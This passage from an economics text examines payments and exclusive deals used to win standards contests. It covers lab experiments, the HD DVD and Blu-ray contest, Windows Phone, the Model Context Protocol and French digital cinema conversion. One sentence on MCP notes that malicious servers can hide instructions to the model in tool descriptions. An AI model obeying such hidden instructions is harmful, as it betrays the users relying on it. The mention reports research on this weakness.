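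If users can join both networks, however, a user who has accepted the incumbent's early offer will also join the entrant, provided a second membership is not too expensive. The incumbent can then profit from signing users early only if it also forbids them to join the entrant. Doganoglu and Wright conclude that a commitment to buy from the incumbent is harmless when users can join both networks and the entrant has no significant economies of scale, while a promise not to buy from the entrant harms competition. In a two-sided market, the incumbent signs sellers to exclusive deals on generous terms and recovers the money from buyers.

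Their examples include networks of florists and money-transfer agents, as well as Nintendo's exclusive games. Florist Telegraph Delivery (FTD), an American network through which florists filled orders for distant customers, admitted only florists who belonged to no competing network. Rival networks emerged after it dropped the rule in a 1956 settlement with the US government. Western Union lost its legal monopoly on wire transfers in 1979, but it had long-term exclusive deals with many of its agents. Citibank tried to enter the market in the mid-1980s and failed. Moneygram succeeded late in the decade as a subsidiary of American Express, which already had a network of travel offices. These histories fit the model, though Western Union's size might have made entry very hard even without exclusive contracts.

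### The case for exclusivity

Exclusivity may also help an entrant. Suppose the sponsor of a new player pays studios to release 20 films in its format. This gives households that own the old player a reason to buy the new one only if the films are exclusive to the new format.

Exclusive deals cost an entrant more than the incumbent. If a film would earn $5 million from owners of the old player and $500,000 from owners of the new one, a studio gives up $5 million by releasing only on the new format, but only $500,000 by releasing only on the old one. The entrant may therefore have to pay ten times as much as the incumbent for exclusivity. It can probably afford exclusive deals only for a few films that sell many players, or with studios that were not going to release on the old format anyway.

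Mark Armstrong and Wright found in a 2006 paper that exclusive deals can promote efficiency. Doganoglu and Wright attribute the contrast with their own result to different assumptions. Armstrong and Wright model two equally placed platforms that compete at the same time, and users whose expectations give both platforms considerable market power. Doganoglu and Wright give one firm a head start. Even in their model, that firm's early offers benefit consumers if users stubbornly expect its rival to win, because the offers offset the rival's advantage and lower prices. The effect of an exclusive deal therefore depends a good deal on which firm asks for it.

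Exclusivity can also protect an investment. A sponsor that trains a studio's engineers may not want a competing format to benefit from the training. Boone, Müller and Suetens (2011), in *Naked exclusion in the lab*, cite models of this kind and note that few field studies can help decide between the two views. Most of those studies concern beer, and their findings conflict on whether exclusive contracts helped or harmed consumers.

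### Experiments on exclusive contracts

Laboratory experiments can fix the stakes and change one feature of the contract at a time. In *Naked Exclusion*, Landeo and Spier (2009) had one participant play an incumbent seller and two others play its buyers. The seller chose from four payments. In some versions the seller could make the buyers unequal offers, and in some the buyers could exchange nonbinding messages before deciding.

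When the buyers could not communicate, unequal offers did not raise the rate of exclusion. When they could communicate and the seller had to treat them equally, the buyers were fairly successful in agreeing to refuse, and sellers responded with more generous offers. Exclusion became more likely again when the seller could make unequal offers. Sellers also used divide and conquer more when buyers could communicate. In the 2007 working paper, Landeo and Spier also report that secret offers made it harder for the seller to exclude profitably.

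The rival had no part in those conversations. Landeo and Spier (2012), in *Exclusive Dealing and Market Foreclosure*, added a fourth participant as the potential entrant, who made no decisions in the game. Letting the entrant communicate with the buyers helped the buyers coordinate on refusing exclusive deals and reduced exclusion. A sponsor may therefore gain something just by telling complementors that its standard is coming, if they believe it.

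Smith (2011), in *An experimental study of exclusive contracts*, varied how many buyers' signatures an incumbent seller needed. The seller had to make every buyer the same offer. According to Boone and colleagues' summary, exclusion became more likely when fewer signatures were enough.

Boone and colleagues tested the prediction that an incumbent can exclude a rival for almost no payment by approaching buyers in turn. In June 2010, 198 students took part in the experiment at a University of Copenhagen laboratory. Each market had one incumbent and two buyers, and one buyer's signature was enough to keep the rival out. A buyer earned 500 points if the rival entered and 165 points, plus any payment it had accepted, if the rival stayed out. Exclusion therefore lost each buyer 335 points before any payment. The incumbent earned 50 points if the rival entered and 500, less its payments, if it didn't.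 Its 450-point gain from exclusion, before payments, was enough to compensate one buyer but not both. No student played the rival, which entered automatically if both buyers refused. Students kept the same role for twenty rounds and met different partners from a group of nine. Each student played only one of four versions of the game.

| How the incumbent made its offers | Exclusion rate | Average payments when exclusion succeeded | Payments in theory |
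|---|---|---|---|
| Both at once, equal | 53% | 286 | 0 to 450 |
| Both at once, unequal allowed | 59% | 254 | 0 to 336 |
| In turn, second buyer sees the first offer | 81% | 248 | 0 or 1 |
| In turn, second buyer does not see the first offer | 74% | 261 | 0 or 1 |

With equal offers, buyers accepted only 35 percent of the time, but the incumbent needed only one of the two to accept. Refusing an offer of $x$ gives a buyer a higher expected payoff only if the other buyer also refuses with a probability above $x/335$. Offers averaged 194, so a buyer had to be at least 58 percent confident that the other would refuse.

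Allowing unequal offers should have raised the exclusion rate to 100 percent, since the incumbent could divide and conquer by offering one buyer 336 and the other nothing. The actual rate was 59 percent, not significantly different from the rate with equal offers. Incumbents used divide and conquer in only about 27 percent of cases, and it earned them an average of 119 points, compared with 183 for other offers. Those who offered both buyers a moderate amount averaged 208. As in the earlier example of three firms, a sponsor can do better by taking a risk than by paying for certainty.

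Approaching buyers in turn raised the exclusion rate significantly. The price offered to the last uncommitted buyer also depended heavily on what the first had done. The incumbent offered the second buyer an average of 6 points or less when the first had accepted, but about 277 when the first had refused, with most offers in that case exceeding 335.

### Why exclusion was not free

In theory, the first buyer accepts an offer of 0 or 1 point. In the experiment, first buyers almost never accepted 35 points or less. Incumbents offered them an average of 182 points when the second buyer could see the offer and 186 when the second buyer could not.

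This looks like the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can only accept or refuse. People in such experiments often turn down small offers, apparently because they resent them. Boone and colleagues make this comparison. They also try a simple bargaining model in which the incumbent and each buyer split the gain from an agreement equally. It predicts an offer of 196 to the first buyer, which is close to what was observed, but 392.5 to the second buyer after a refusal, which is far too high.

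Resentment may not be needed to explain the refusals, though. After a first buyer refused, the second accepted only 51 percent of the time when offers were visible and 43 percent in the other version. Some incumbents risked a low offer, and at least a quarter of second buyers rejected even offers above 335, although accepting would have earned them slightly more. A first buyer who refused therefore had roughly an even chance of seeing the rival enter. With 335 points at stake, refusing was worth about 164 points on average with visible offers and 191 in the other version, so first buyers who held out for something near the average offer were judging their position well.

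The argument that early signatures cost almost nothing holds only if every later step goes as predicted. In practice, a sponsor should expect to pay the first complementor a substantial amount if anyone involved doubts that the sponsor could or would buy the next signature.

Secrecy made little difference when the offers came in turn, and the gap between 81 and 74 percent was not statistically significant. This need not conflict with Landeo and Spier's result on secret offers, or with Miklós-Thal and Shaffer's theory that divide and conquer depends on public ones, because Boone and colleagues hid only the size of the first offer. The second buyer still knew whether the first had signed. A sponsor may therefore be able to keep its prices confidential as long as it makes public who has signed.

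The published version, *Naked Exclusion in the Lab* (Boone, Müller and Suetens, 2014), retains the two main findings, that approaching buyers in turn raises exclusion and that exclusion remains expensive. *Naked Exclusion* (Boone, Müller and Suetens, 2009), which used an earlier design, found a weaker result, with unequal offers raising exclusion only when they were both sequential and secret. The students in that study had first played the version with equal offers, and refusing successfully there may have made them more willing to refuse again.

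### From students to firms

At the Copenhagen exchange rate of 10 kroner for 500 points, the 335 points that a buyer stood to lose were worth about 90 euro cents. Students earned an average of €19 for a session of about 90 minutes. Refusing a low offer out of irritation cost them very little, while a studio that did the same could lose millions, so firms might accept lower offers than students did. Practice over twenty rounds also moved the students somewhat closer to the theory, though a firm deciding whether to support a new standard does not get twenty attempts. Exclusion rates tended to rise over the rounds when unequal offers were possible, and payments fell when the second buyer could see the first offer.

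A studio that turns down a poor offer may get a better one next time, because the sponsor remembers. The students were paired at random, so they had little chance to build such a reputation and one less reason to refuse. They also knew what everyone stood to gain or lose, whereas a firm has to guess at the quality of a rival standard and the finances of its sponsor. The rival could not bid in any of these experiments. A sponsor with a better standard and enough money could have outbid the incumbent for at least some of the signatures.

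For these reasons, the rates of 53 to 81 percent are a poor guide to how often real sponsors succeed in excluding rivals. Comparisons between versions are more useful, since the students and stakes were similar and only the rules changed. They are good evidence that communication helps buyers facing equal offers, and reasonable evidence that signing buyers one after another helps an incumbent. Exclusion also happened even though buyers could see the whole payoff table, which is evidence against any claim that this kind of exclusion cannot happen. Hossain and Morgan's more reassuring result on inferior products may not apply here, because an exclusive contract prevents buyers from switching later, which is how a market could correct itself.

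The finding on communication is the hardest of these to apply, because competition law restricts what competing firms may agree among themselves. Two studios that jointly promised to refuse a format's exclusive contracts could face legal trouble. Boone and colleagues propose that competition authorities instead watch for sponsors who sign exclusive deals one after another, since contracts meant to protect an investment don't need to be signed in sequence. Signing in sequence is fairly weak evidence of intent, because a small consortium with one negotiator would do so whatever its motives.

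## Case histories of payments in standards contests

In August 2007 two film studios agreed to release their high-definition films only on HD DVD, reportedly in return for $150 million. The format had failed six months later. Microsoft paid developers to bring their apps to Windows Phone, which also failed. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software, spread within about a year, and its sponsor is not known to have paid anyone to adopt it. The details of these three cases are more complicated than their outcomes, which suggest that payments don't work. In the disc contest, outsiders can know little about what anyone paid.

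### Two discs that would not play in each other's machines

Sony led the companies behind Blu-ray, and Toshiba led those behind HD DVD. The fullest history of the contest is den Uijl's doctoral thesis, *The Emergence of De-facto Standards*. A Blu-ray disc held 25 gigabytes per layer and an HD DVD held 15, but HD DVDs were cheaper to make. Converting a DVD factory was projected to cost $150,000 for HD DVD and $3 million for Blu-ray.

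The first inducements were changes to Blu-ray's design. Twentieth Century Fox and Disney wanted stronger copy protection as well as region codes, which let a studio control a disc's release date and price in each part of the world. The Blu-ray group agreed to both, and the two studios pledged their support in 2004. Hewlett-Packard and Dell joined after the group replaced Sony's own file system with one that nobody owned. At the end of 2004, Blu-ray and HD DVD each had the support of three of the six major studios. A year later Warner and Paramount, which had backed HD DVD, decided to release films on Blu-ray as well.

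Both sides then sold machines at a loss. Toshiba's first American players went on sale in April 2006 for about $500, though their components alone cost about $674. That November Sony launched the PlayStation 3 with a Blu-ray drive in every console, and it lost an estimated $200 or more on each one. Sony could hope to recover most of this loss from the fee it collected on every PlayStation 3 game, but Toshiba had no way to recover its losses. Microsoft sold an HD DVD drive as an optional extra for its Xbox 360, and fewer than 2 percent of Xbox owners bought one.

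Den Uijl's figures for total worldwide sales, in millions of machines, show the effect:

| | Mid-2007 | End of 2007 | March 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blu-ray players and recorders | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| PlayStation 3 consoles | 3.41 | 8.64 | 10.54 |
| HD DVD players and recorders | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| HD DVD drives for the Xbox 360 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

By mid-2007, Blu-ray led HD DVD by about nine to one if the PlayStation 3 was counted. Without the console, HD DVD was slightly ahead, and its backers argued that this was the fairer comparison because people bought the PlayStation 3 for games.

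Disc sales suggest the truth lay in between. Consumers bought 2.1 million Blu-ray discs and 1.1 million HD DVDs between January and mid-August 2007, according to figures in the Los Angeles Times' *2 studios bet HD DVD will be a hit*. An analyst quoted there estimated that 90 percent of Blu-ray films were playing on PlayStation 3s. If that is right, all other Blu-ray players accounted for only about 200,000 discs, and HD DVD would have been far ahead without the console, though some console owners would presumably have bought a player instead.

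By mid-2007, retailers had begun to choose between Blu-ray and HD DVD. The rental chain Blockbuster tried both formats in 250 stores and found that Blu-ray made up more than 70 percent of high-definition rentals. In June 2007 it chose to offer only Blu-ray in 1,450 stores. In July Target decided to stock only Blu-ray players, though it may not have been responding only to demand. The Los Angeles Times' *A slow-motion fight scene in high definition* reported that Sony and three studios had paid Target for prominent display after a bidding war. The article's only description of the sum came from a competitor, who called it "jaw-dropping".

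### What the $150 million was

Paramount had been releasing films on both HD DVD and Blu-ray, and DreamWorks Animation had not yet released any on either. On 20 August 2007 they announced that they would release films only on HD DVD, except those directed by Steven Spielberg. Two bloggers, the Hollywood journalist Nikki Finke and the analyst Richard Greenfield, wrote that Paramount would get $50 million and DreamWorks Animation $100 million.

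The *New York Times* then reported a total of about $150 million in cash and promotional guarantees. Its sources were two unnamed executives at Viacom, Paramount's owner, according to TV Technology's *Two movie studios support HD-DVD format*. Another summary of the press coverage, MovieWeb's *Studio Briefing* (2007), describes the $150 million as promotion spread over 18 months, with an undisclosed amount of cash in addition. It is therefore unclear whether the $150 million includes the cash.

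Asked about the reported payments to studios, Paramount and the HD DVD group said they never discuss business terms, according to Gizmodo's *HD DVD Paid $150 million to Studios for "Promotional Consideration"*. Toshiba declined to comment on payments and said the studios had chosen HD DVD on its merits. Microsoft, the format's other major backer, denied giving the studios any financial incentive, in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *NYT Confirms Movie Studios Paid to Support HD DVD* (2007).

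Better evidence came out later. HEXUS quoted Jeffrey Katzenberg, who ran DreamWorks Animation, as saying the studio had been "well-compensated for our support". Viacom reported receiving $29 million in cash for Paramount's exclusive support, according to den Uijl.

One-off revenue that DreamWorks Animation (2008) reported for the first half of 2008 may account for part of the rest. Its quarterly filing attributes the money to a "strategic relationship" but does not name the partner where it describes this revenue. The money made up slightly less than half of the $46.4 million the company booked for *Kung Fu Panda* and slightly less than a third of the $74.5 million for *Bee Movie*, or about $48 million in total at most. Toshiba is a plausible partner, because Katzenberg had said that characters from both films would probably help to market HD DVD, and the relationship ended in the quarter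 after Toshiba gave up. Even if this inference is right, the two companies' accounts explain only about $77 million. The remainder could be advertising that Toshiba bought itself, money booked in other periods, or exaggeration.

The exclusive deal was reportedly for 18 months, which TechRadar's *Paramount could support Blu-ray again by 2009* called a sign of desperation, given the price. It would have lasted until about February 2009, but Paramount announced its return to Blu-ray in February 2008, one day after Toshiba withdrew, and issued its last HD DVD titles in early March, according to TV Technology's *HD DVD's End Days for Paramount, too, but not Dreamworks* (2008). DreamWorks Animation took longer to leave. Katzenberg said that it still had an obligation to Toshiba, and CRN's *DreamWorks' Blu-ray Blues* describes the studio waiting for Toshiba to decide what to do about the release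 of *Bee Movie*. A complementor that sells its exclusivity therefore also has to consider that the sponsor may abandon the format before the contract ends.

### Warner's choice

After August, Warner was the only major studio still supporting both formats. It was also the largest seller of DVDs, with 18 to 20 percent of American sales, according to Reuters' *Warner Bros. to Back Blu-ray DVD Format Exclusively* (2008). Warner had tried to avoid choosing a format by showing a disc in January 2007 with one layer in each. The disc would also have spared households the choice, but no other studio would adopt it.

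Warner chose Blu-ray on 4 January 2008. Netflix and Best Buy said on 11 February that they would phase out HD DVD, and Wal-Mart, which sold about 40 percent of all DVDs in the United States, followed on 15 February, according to ABC News' *Timeline*. Toshiba announced its withdrawal on 19 February, in a press release that Engadget's *Official* (2008) reproduced. Toshiba's president, Atsutoshi Nishida, attributed the decision to Warner's move, according to Stereophile's *Blu-ray the Winner*.

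It is unknown whether Sony paid for Warner's support. The Toronto *Globe and Mail* described an auction in which Sony outbid Toshiba with about $400 million. That account survives in a forum post on VGChartz, which adds that neither Sony nor Warner would confirm the figure. Den Uijl instead describes a discount on patent and disc-manufacturing fees, rumoured to be worth $400 million to $500 million.

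Three Warner executives denied that money had decided the company's choice of format. Kevin Tsujihara, head of home entertainment, rejected rumours of a payment of $250 million to $500 million in a conference call reported by High-Def Digest (2008). Barry Meyer, chief executive, told the Los Angeles Times, in *DVD format war appears to be over*, that there had been no bidding contest. Ron Sanders, president of Warner Home Video, answered "I wish" when asked whether Sony had paid, according to CDRinfo. Unlike the reports of payment, these denials are on the record, but executives who had sold their support would have had good reason to deny it. Meyer's denial of a big cheque would also be consistent with a discount on fees, but Tsujihara's is harder to reconcile with one.

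Warner did have a reason to choose a format without being paid. Its press release cited consumer demand (Warner Bros., 2008), and Tsujihara said there was evidence that the format war had hurt DVD sales over the holidays (Fortt, 2008). American DVD sales had just fallen for the first time. People were most likely to buy a high-definition player when they bought a new television, and Warner was seeing them buy the television without the player. In a Forrester survey, 28 percent of people said the format war was keeping them from buying.

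Tsujihara valued worldwide retail sales of home video at $42 billion a year. If Warner's worldwide share was close to its American one, customers spent about $8 billion a year on its discs, and the rumoured payment of $400 million would be 5 percent of that. This is enough to influence a studio that thought the formats were about equal, but probably too little to make a studio back a format that it expected to lose.

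### Did money decide it?

The payment to Paramount and DreamWorks Animation did not win the contest for Toshiba or close the gap in disc sales, even though HD DVD's backers also cut the price of some players to $100 that autumn. Blu-ray was outselling HD DVD by two to one before the deal. By the end of the year the ratio was still two to one according to the *Los Angeles Times*, or three to one according to den Uijl.

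Blu-ray's installed base explains its win better than the studio payments do. Blu-ray led in disc sales, and Blockbuster had moved to it, before either reported payment to a studio. The lead came mostly from the PlayStation 3, which people were buying for other reasons, so releasing more films on HD DVD could do little to reduce it.

But Sony had paid for much of that installed base. Den Uijl puts its total loss on the PlayStation 3 at more than $3 billion, about twenty times the reported payment to the two studios. Only part of that loss can fairly be attributed to Blu-ray, because Sony was also competing in the games market. Both sponsors spent heavily, and comparing what they bought is more useful than comparing how much they spent. Sony put players in homes. Toshiba also subsidised players, but far fewer people bought them, and it then tried to make up the difference with films.

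Installed base doesn't fully explain the outcome, because Warner still had to choose a format. The order of Toshiba's moves may also have mattered. Warner, like the last studio in the Red and Blue example, could probably ask the highest price, and den Uijl thinks that signing Paramount first alarmed the Blu-ray group into going after Warner. The rumoured payments are weak evidence, but they fit the example well, at $150 million for the earlier pair and $400 million or more for Warner.

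Some reports, none with a named source, give money a larger role. Sound & Vision repeats a claim from Gizmodo that Warner preferred HD DVD and was waiting for Toshiba to sign one more studio. In this account, Fox agreed to switch to HD DVD but backed out at the last minute. According to other reports, Sony gave Fox $120 million in promotional money. If all this is true, a better offer to Fox might have changed the result despite the PlayStation 3.

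The console probably gave Blu-ray a lead that Toshiba was not willing to pay enough to overcome, and Warner's decision, whether or not it was paid for, probably determined when the contest ended. In *Why Blu-ray vs. HD-DVD Is Not VHS vs. Betamax*, Christ and Slowak (2009) give a reason one supplier could matter so much. Consumers who cannot tell which format is better wait for a winner, so suppliers have to act before demand exists.

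Winning may not have been worth the cost. In September 2007, the *Los Angeles Times* estimated that the licence fees at stake could reach $10 billion or more. But from 2008 to 2011, Blu-ray sold only a fraction as many discs as DVD, while viewers moved to video on demand. Toshiba reported a loss of about $1 billion on HD DVD and applied to join the Blu-ray group in August 2009.

### Windows Phone and the cost of keeping an app alive

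Microsoft launched Windows Phone late in 2010, about three years after the first iPhone and two years after the first phone running Google's Android. Microsoft needed apps that people already used on those phones. In April 2012 the *New York Times* reported that Microsoft was financing Windows Phone versions of well-known apps, including Foursquare, a service for sharing one's location. App makers told the newspaper that creating such a version would otherwise cost them $60,000 to $600,000, an estimate that gives only a rough idea of what Microsoft paid.

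In June 2013 *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported, citing unnamed people, that Microsoft had offered some companies $100,000 or more for apps. The payments Microsoft publicly announced were much smaller. A promotion that spring offered $100 per new app, up to $2,000 per developer, which was more likely to attract quick, simple apps than the missing ones that people wanted.

A payment that covers the cost of building an app leaves the developer with the cost of maintaining it. Suppose an app costs $100,000 to build and $30,000 a year to update, and each user is worth 50 cents a year to the developer. If Microsoft pays the $100,000, the developer loses nothing by releasing the app, but will keep updating it only if at least 60,000 people use it. With fewer users, the developer does better to take the money, release the app and not update it. Microsoft could have paid for updates too, but it would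 have had to keep paying until the app had enough users.

Windows Phone never reached 5 percent of worldwide smartphone sales, though it did better in parts of Europe. During 2015 Chase, Bank of America, American Airlines and Pinterest were among the companies that dropped their apps. Microsoft may not have paid for these apps, but their owners faced the same question of whether the platform had enough users to justify keeping them. In October 2017 Joe Belfiore, a Microsoft executive, wrote publicly that Microsoft had paid developers and had even written apps for them, but that there were too few users for most companies to invest.

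The apps Microsoft paid for failed to bring users partly because they were already available on other phones. Getting Foursquare onto Windows Phone removed one reason to avoid the phone, but didn't give iPhone owners a reason to switch. Filling the gaps one app at a time was also slow. Even if Windows Phone had nine out of every ten apps that people wanted, someone who relied on ten apps would have only a $0.9^{10}$, or about 35 percent, chance of finding them all, assuming the gaps were random. Microsoft also couldn't fill some gaps by paying for apps. Google, which owned the rival Android system, blocked a YouTube app that Microsoft had built in 2013.

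Windows Phone might well have failed even with every app, because it had other problems. Owners of the first Windows Phones, part of a small installed base, could not upgrade to the 2012 version. Google also let phone makers use Android without a licence fee.

### The Model Context Protocol

To search a company's files or update its calendar, an AI model needs a connection to each system. Connecting ten AI applications to a hundred tools could take 1,000 separate connectors without a standard, but only 110 implementations if each application and each tool supports a shared one. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to serve as such a standard.

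Anthropic supported both sides of the market when it launched MCP. Its Claude desktop application could use MCP immediately, so anyone who connected a tool had potential users. Anthropic also released free programming kits and ready-made connectors for services such as Google Drive, Slack and GitHub, so the application had something to connect to. The payments company Block adopted MCP early, and makers of programming tools such as Zed and Replit began working with it.

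OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor, announced support for MCP in March 2025, and Google did so in April. Microsoft added MCP to its tools for building AI assistants that spring. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it co-founded with Block and OpenAI within the Linux Foundation, an organization that looks after widely used open software. By Anthropic's own count, MCP then had more than 10,000 active public servers (the programs that expose a tool through MCP), and its programming kits had over 97 million downloads a month. The download figure doesn't show how many users MCP has, because automated systems download the same kit repeatedly.

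Free software acted like a subsidy here by reducing what a company lost if it backed the wrong standard. A film studio that backed the losing disc gave up sales on the winning one, whereas a company that wrote an MCP connector kept its existing connections and risked perhaps a few days of a programmer's time. In the game between studios and households at the start, this is like cutting the studios' loss from 2 to almost nothing, so that a very small inducement is enough to persuade them.

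OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had all adopted MCP months before Anthropic gave it to a foundation, so neutral governance probably did less to win the first adopters than people might assume. The protocol had an open licence from the beginning, which let them use it without fees and continue with their own version if Anthropic became difficult. The foundation may matter more for keeping them, since a competitor has less reason to develop a replacement for a standard it helps run.

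MCP was also lucky in its timing, because companies were starting to build AI systems that act through other software and it had no established rival for this job. It spread quickly despite security weaknesses. The original specification had no standard way for a remote server to check who was calling it, until a revision in March 2025 added one. Security researchers soon showed that a malicious server could hide instructions to the model in a tool's description.

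### What case histories cannot show

In these cases, the two standards whose sponsors paid complementors lost, and the one that spread had no known payments. But a sponsor has most reason to pay when its standard is behind, and HD DVD and Windows Phone were both well behind when the reported payments began. If payments raised a weak standard's chance of winning from 10 to 30 percent, and strong standards won 80 percent of the time without them, most sponsors that paid would still lose and most that didn't would win.

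Judging what a payment achieved requires knowing what would have happened without it. Before August 2007, many analysts thought the disc contest was nearly over. If they were right, the payment delayed the defeat of Toshiba's format by a few months. If den Uijl is right that the deal provoked the Blu-ray group, it may have hastened that defeat. The events are consistent with both accounts, and there is no other high-definition disc contest to compare them with.

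Secrecy makes the problem worse. Company accounts support perhaps half of the reported sum for the best-documented payment here, and part of that depends on guessing a partner's name. Warner may have received $400 million or nothing. An estimate of the cost of adoption based on figures like these could be very wrong. The participants' explanations are not neutral either, since Warner preferred to credit consumers and Toshiba preferred to blame Warner.

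The sample is also biased towards famous cases. People remember the disc contest because large companies fought it in public over familiar products. A sponsor that quietly paid a few firms to adopt an industrial standard, and succeeded, would have no reason to tell anyone, and few journalists would ask. Quiet failures also go unreported, so the famous cases don't show whether quiet payments succeed more often than they fail.

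Individual cases can still disprove sweeping claims. HD DVD shows that buying exclusive support from major complementors is not always enough, and MCP shows that a sponsor's direct competitors may adopt its standard without any known cash payment. Windows Phone shows that payments can fail because of running costs, so a sponsor can check in advance who will bear them. Estimating how much adoption a given payment buys requires data on many comparable adopters facing different conditions, such as the thousands of cinemas that had to decide when to install digital projectors.

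## Statistical estimates from industries with complementary products

If counties with many public chargers also have many electric cars, the chargers may have attracted the buyers, the cars may have attracted the chargers, or a third factor such as wealth or environmental concern may have increased both. Data on who adopted and when are not enough to separate these explanations, so they can't show what a payment to either side achieved.

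A small example shows how large the error can be. Let $c$ and $k$ be the percentage changes in a county's electric cars and chargers:

$$c = 0.4k + u, \qquad k = 0.5c + v$$

Here 1 percent more chargers brings 0.4 percent more cars, and 1 percent more cars brings 0.5 percent more chargers. Everything else that affects cars is in $u$, and everything else that affects chargers is in $v$. If a new car model sets $u$ to 10, cars rise by 12.5 percent and chargers by 6.25 percent. A researcher who assumed the chargers caused the rise in cars would conclude that 1 percent more chargers brings 2 percent more cars, five times the true effect. If a grant for chargers sets $v$ to 10 instead, chargers rise by 12.5 percent and cars by 5 percent, so dividing the rise in cars by the rise in chargers gives the correct effect, 0.4 percent.

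In economics, an instrument is something that shifts only one side of the market, either users or the firms that serve them. Instruments are hard to find because most things that make a product attractive to users also make it attractive to those firms.

Even with a good instrument, researchers can estimate only the strength of the link. A sponsor also wants to know how many people would have adopted without its payment, and what a larger payment would have done. Researchers answer these questions with a structural model. They specify what each firm or buyer wants, find the costs and benefits that best explain the decisions in the data, and simulate the market with the payment removed or changed. The simulation can be inaccurate if people do not behave as the model assumes.

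### Digital projectors in French cinemas

The switch from 35mm film to digital projection saved distributors money on every copy but required cinemas to buy the equipment. *Estimating the Costs of Standardization* (Caoui 2022) studies the switch in France, which began around 2005 and ended in 2014. Supplying a copy of a French or other European movie cost about €950 on 35mm film and €350 in digital form. The average list price of a digital projector fell from €88,000 in 2005 to €40,000 in 2012.

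Distributors shared their savings with cinemas through the virtual print fee, which they paid when a cinema booked a film in digital form. Early schemes set the fee so that a distributor's total cost was no higher than for a film print, according to Cinepedia's *Business FAQs*. On the French figures, that would allow a fee of up to €600. At that rate, 42 bookings would cover half the price of a €50,000 projector. The fees typically covered about half, and the cinema paid the rest. In France, distributors and cinemas negotiated the fees until a law of September 2010 made them compulsory.

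The fee depended on bookings, so a cinema could not collect it by buying a projector and leaving it idle. A cinema could also lose the fee for a film if a breakdown cancelled the film's shows. Payments usually stopped after five or six years, or earlier if they had paid off the equipment. The scheme did not need an owner of the standard who could recover the money later, because distributors together saved over $1 billion a year by going digital.

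The fee worked less well for small cinemas that received films two or three weeks after release. A distributor saves on a print only when it would otherwise have made a new one, so cinemas showing new releases benefited most, according to Cinepedia. Many small French cinemas could not collect enough in fees to buy a projector, and the national and regional governments gave them grants.

Caoui compiled the number of digital screens in each cinema at 13 dates, about six months apart, from June 2005 to April 2012. The analysis covers the 399 cinemas with at least four screens. It excludes smaller ones because grants paid some or all of their costs on a timetable that officials chose, so their conversion dates are weak evidence of what digital projection was worth to them.

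In the model, each cinema decides every six months how many more screens to convert. Its profit for the period, compared with staying on film, is

$$\pi(s,h) - a(p + \varepsilon)$$

where $s$ is the number of screens already converted, $h$ is the share of films available in digital form, $a$ is the number of screens it converts now, $p$ is the current cost per screen after the distributors' contribution, and $\varepsilon$ is an extra cost or saving that only the cinema knows about. When 40 percent of films are available digitally, a five-screen cinema can make full use of two digital screens, but a third would add less. As cinemas convert, distributors release more films digitally, which benefits every other cinema with a digital screen. No cinema takes that benefit to others into account.

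Caoui's instrument is the number of films released digitally in the United States. An American film released digitally at home was more likely to be released digitally in France, while digital projectors in France probably had little influence on American releases. The instrument would be less reliable if something pushed cinemas and distributors in both countries towards digital at the same time.

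Caoui estimates that a digital screen saved the average cinema about €4,900 every six months, mostly in labour costs. This is plausible, since a projectionist earned at least €9,000 in six months and cinemas replaced them with lower-paid staff.

A cinema could still gain by waiting. Converting a screen cost about €70,000 on average over the period, and the cost fell by roughly €2,000 every six months. At the discount rate in the model, postponing the payment by six months is worth another €3,500. A cinema that waited six months would therefore gain about €5,500 and give up €4,900.

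### What a subsidy to cinemas would have added

Caoui simulated what would have happened under other arrangements. In one, a planner chooses each cinema's conversion date to maximise the cinemas' combined profit, while distributors respond to the number of digital screens as before. In another, distributors must offer every film in digital form from 2005, as well as on physical film where needed, and cinemas choose when to convert. Other simulations add a subsidy for all 399 cinemas or only for those with four to seven screens.

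| Simulation | Cinemas' profit after all conversion costs (€ million) | Change from the market outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Market outcome | 76.2 | – |
| 25% subsidy to all | 82.2 | +7.9% |
| 50% subsidy to all | 70.6 | −7.4% |
| 75% subsidy to all | 60.2 | −21.0% |
| 25% subsidy to smaller cinemas | 82.0 | +7.7% |
| 50% subsidy to smaller cinemas | 79.0 | +3.7% |
| 75% subsidy to smaller cinemas | 73.5 | −3.5% |
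| Planner chooses for cinemas | 82.3 | +8.0% |
| All films available digitally from 2005 | 90.7 | +19.0% |

The market outcome is 16 percent below the best result in the table. The gap between the market outcome and the planner's result makes up 41 percent of that loss, and Caoui attributes it to benefits that cinemas ignored when deciding whether to convert. The other 59 percent, calculated as a remainder, comes from delay among distributors. It therefore includes both their doubts about whether other distributors would go digital and the benefits to one another that they ignored.

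The delay was larger early in adoption. The market reached 10 percent adoption 0.8 to 3 years later than in the two better scenarios, but reached 90 percent only 0.3 to 0.5 years later.

A 25 percent subsidy to all cinemas does almost as well as the planner. Larger subsidies do worse than no subsidy, because cinemas then buy expensive projectors too early. The profit figures deduct the full cost of conversion, whoever pays it. Total conversion costs with the 25 percent subsidy are €136 million, so the subsidy would be roughly €34 million, for a gain of €6 million. The cinemas keep the other €28 million, so it isn't wasted, but if the government had to raise the money through harmful taxes, the harm could easily cancel the €6 million gain. Restricting the subsidy to smaller cinemas achieves nearly the same gain and costs the government about 65 percent less.

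The planner's result is close to the limit of what any subsidy to cinemas could achieve, since the planner picks the best timing for them. Gaining the further €8.4 million would require distributors to change what they do. Caoui therefore concludes that coordinating distributors would have been more effective than subsidising cinemas. Distributors would also have been better off in this simulation, because their savings from digital copies exceeded the cost of supplying two formats.

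In the simulation, however, a rule compels every distributor to act. A sponsor without that power would have to persuade or pay distributors, and Caoui does not estimate what that would cost, so the simulation does not compare two ways of spending the same money.

Every simulation also includes the virtual print fee, since $p$ is the cost after the distributors' contribution. The results therefore measure what a further subsidy would have added, but not how much longer cinemas would have taken to convert without the fee, which may have been the most important payment.

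The planner's result also depends on how strongly distributors respond to new digital screens. Caoui fits the rule

$$h = D^{0.52}\,h_{US}^{0.21}$$

where $D$ is the share of French screens that are digital and $h_{US}$ is the share of American films released digitally. If every American film were digital, raising the share of French digital screens from 25 to 50 percent would raise the share of films available digitally from 49 to 70 percent. But this rule comes from a short series of national figures without an instrument for French screens. If both shares rose partly for some other reason, the rule exaggerates the benefit of subsidising cinemas.

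### Electronic payments between American banks

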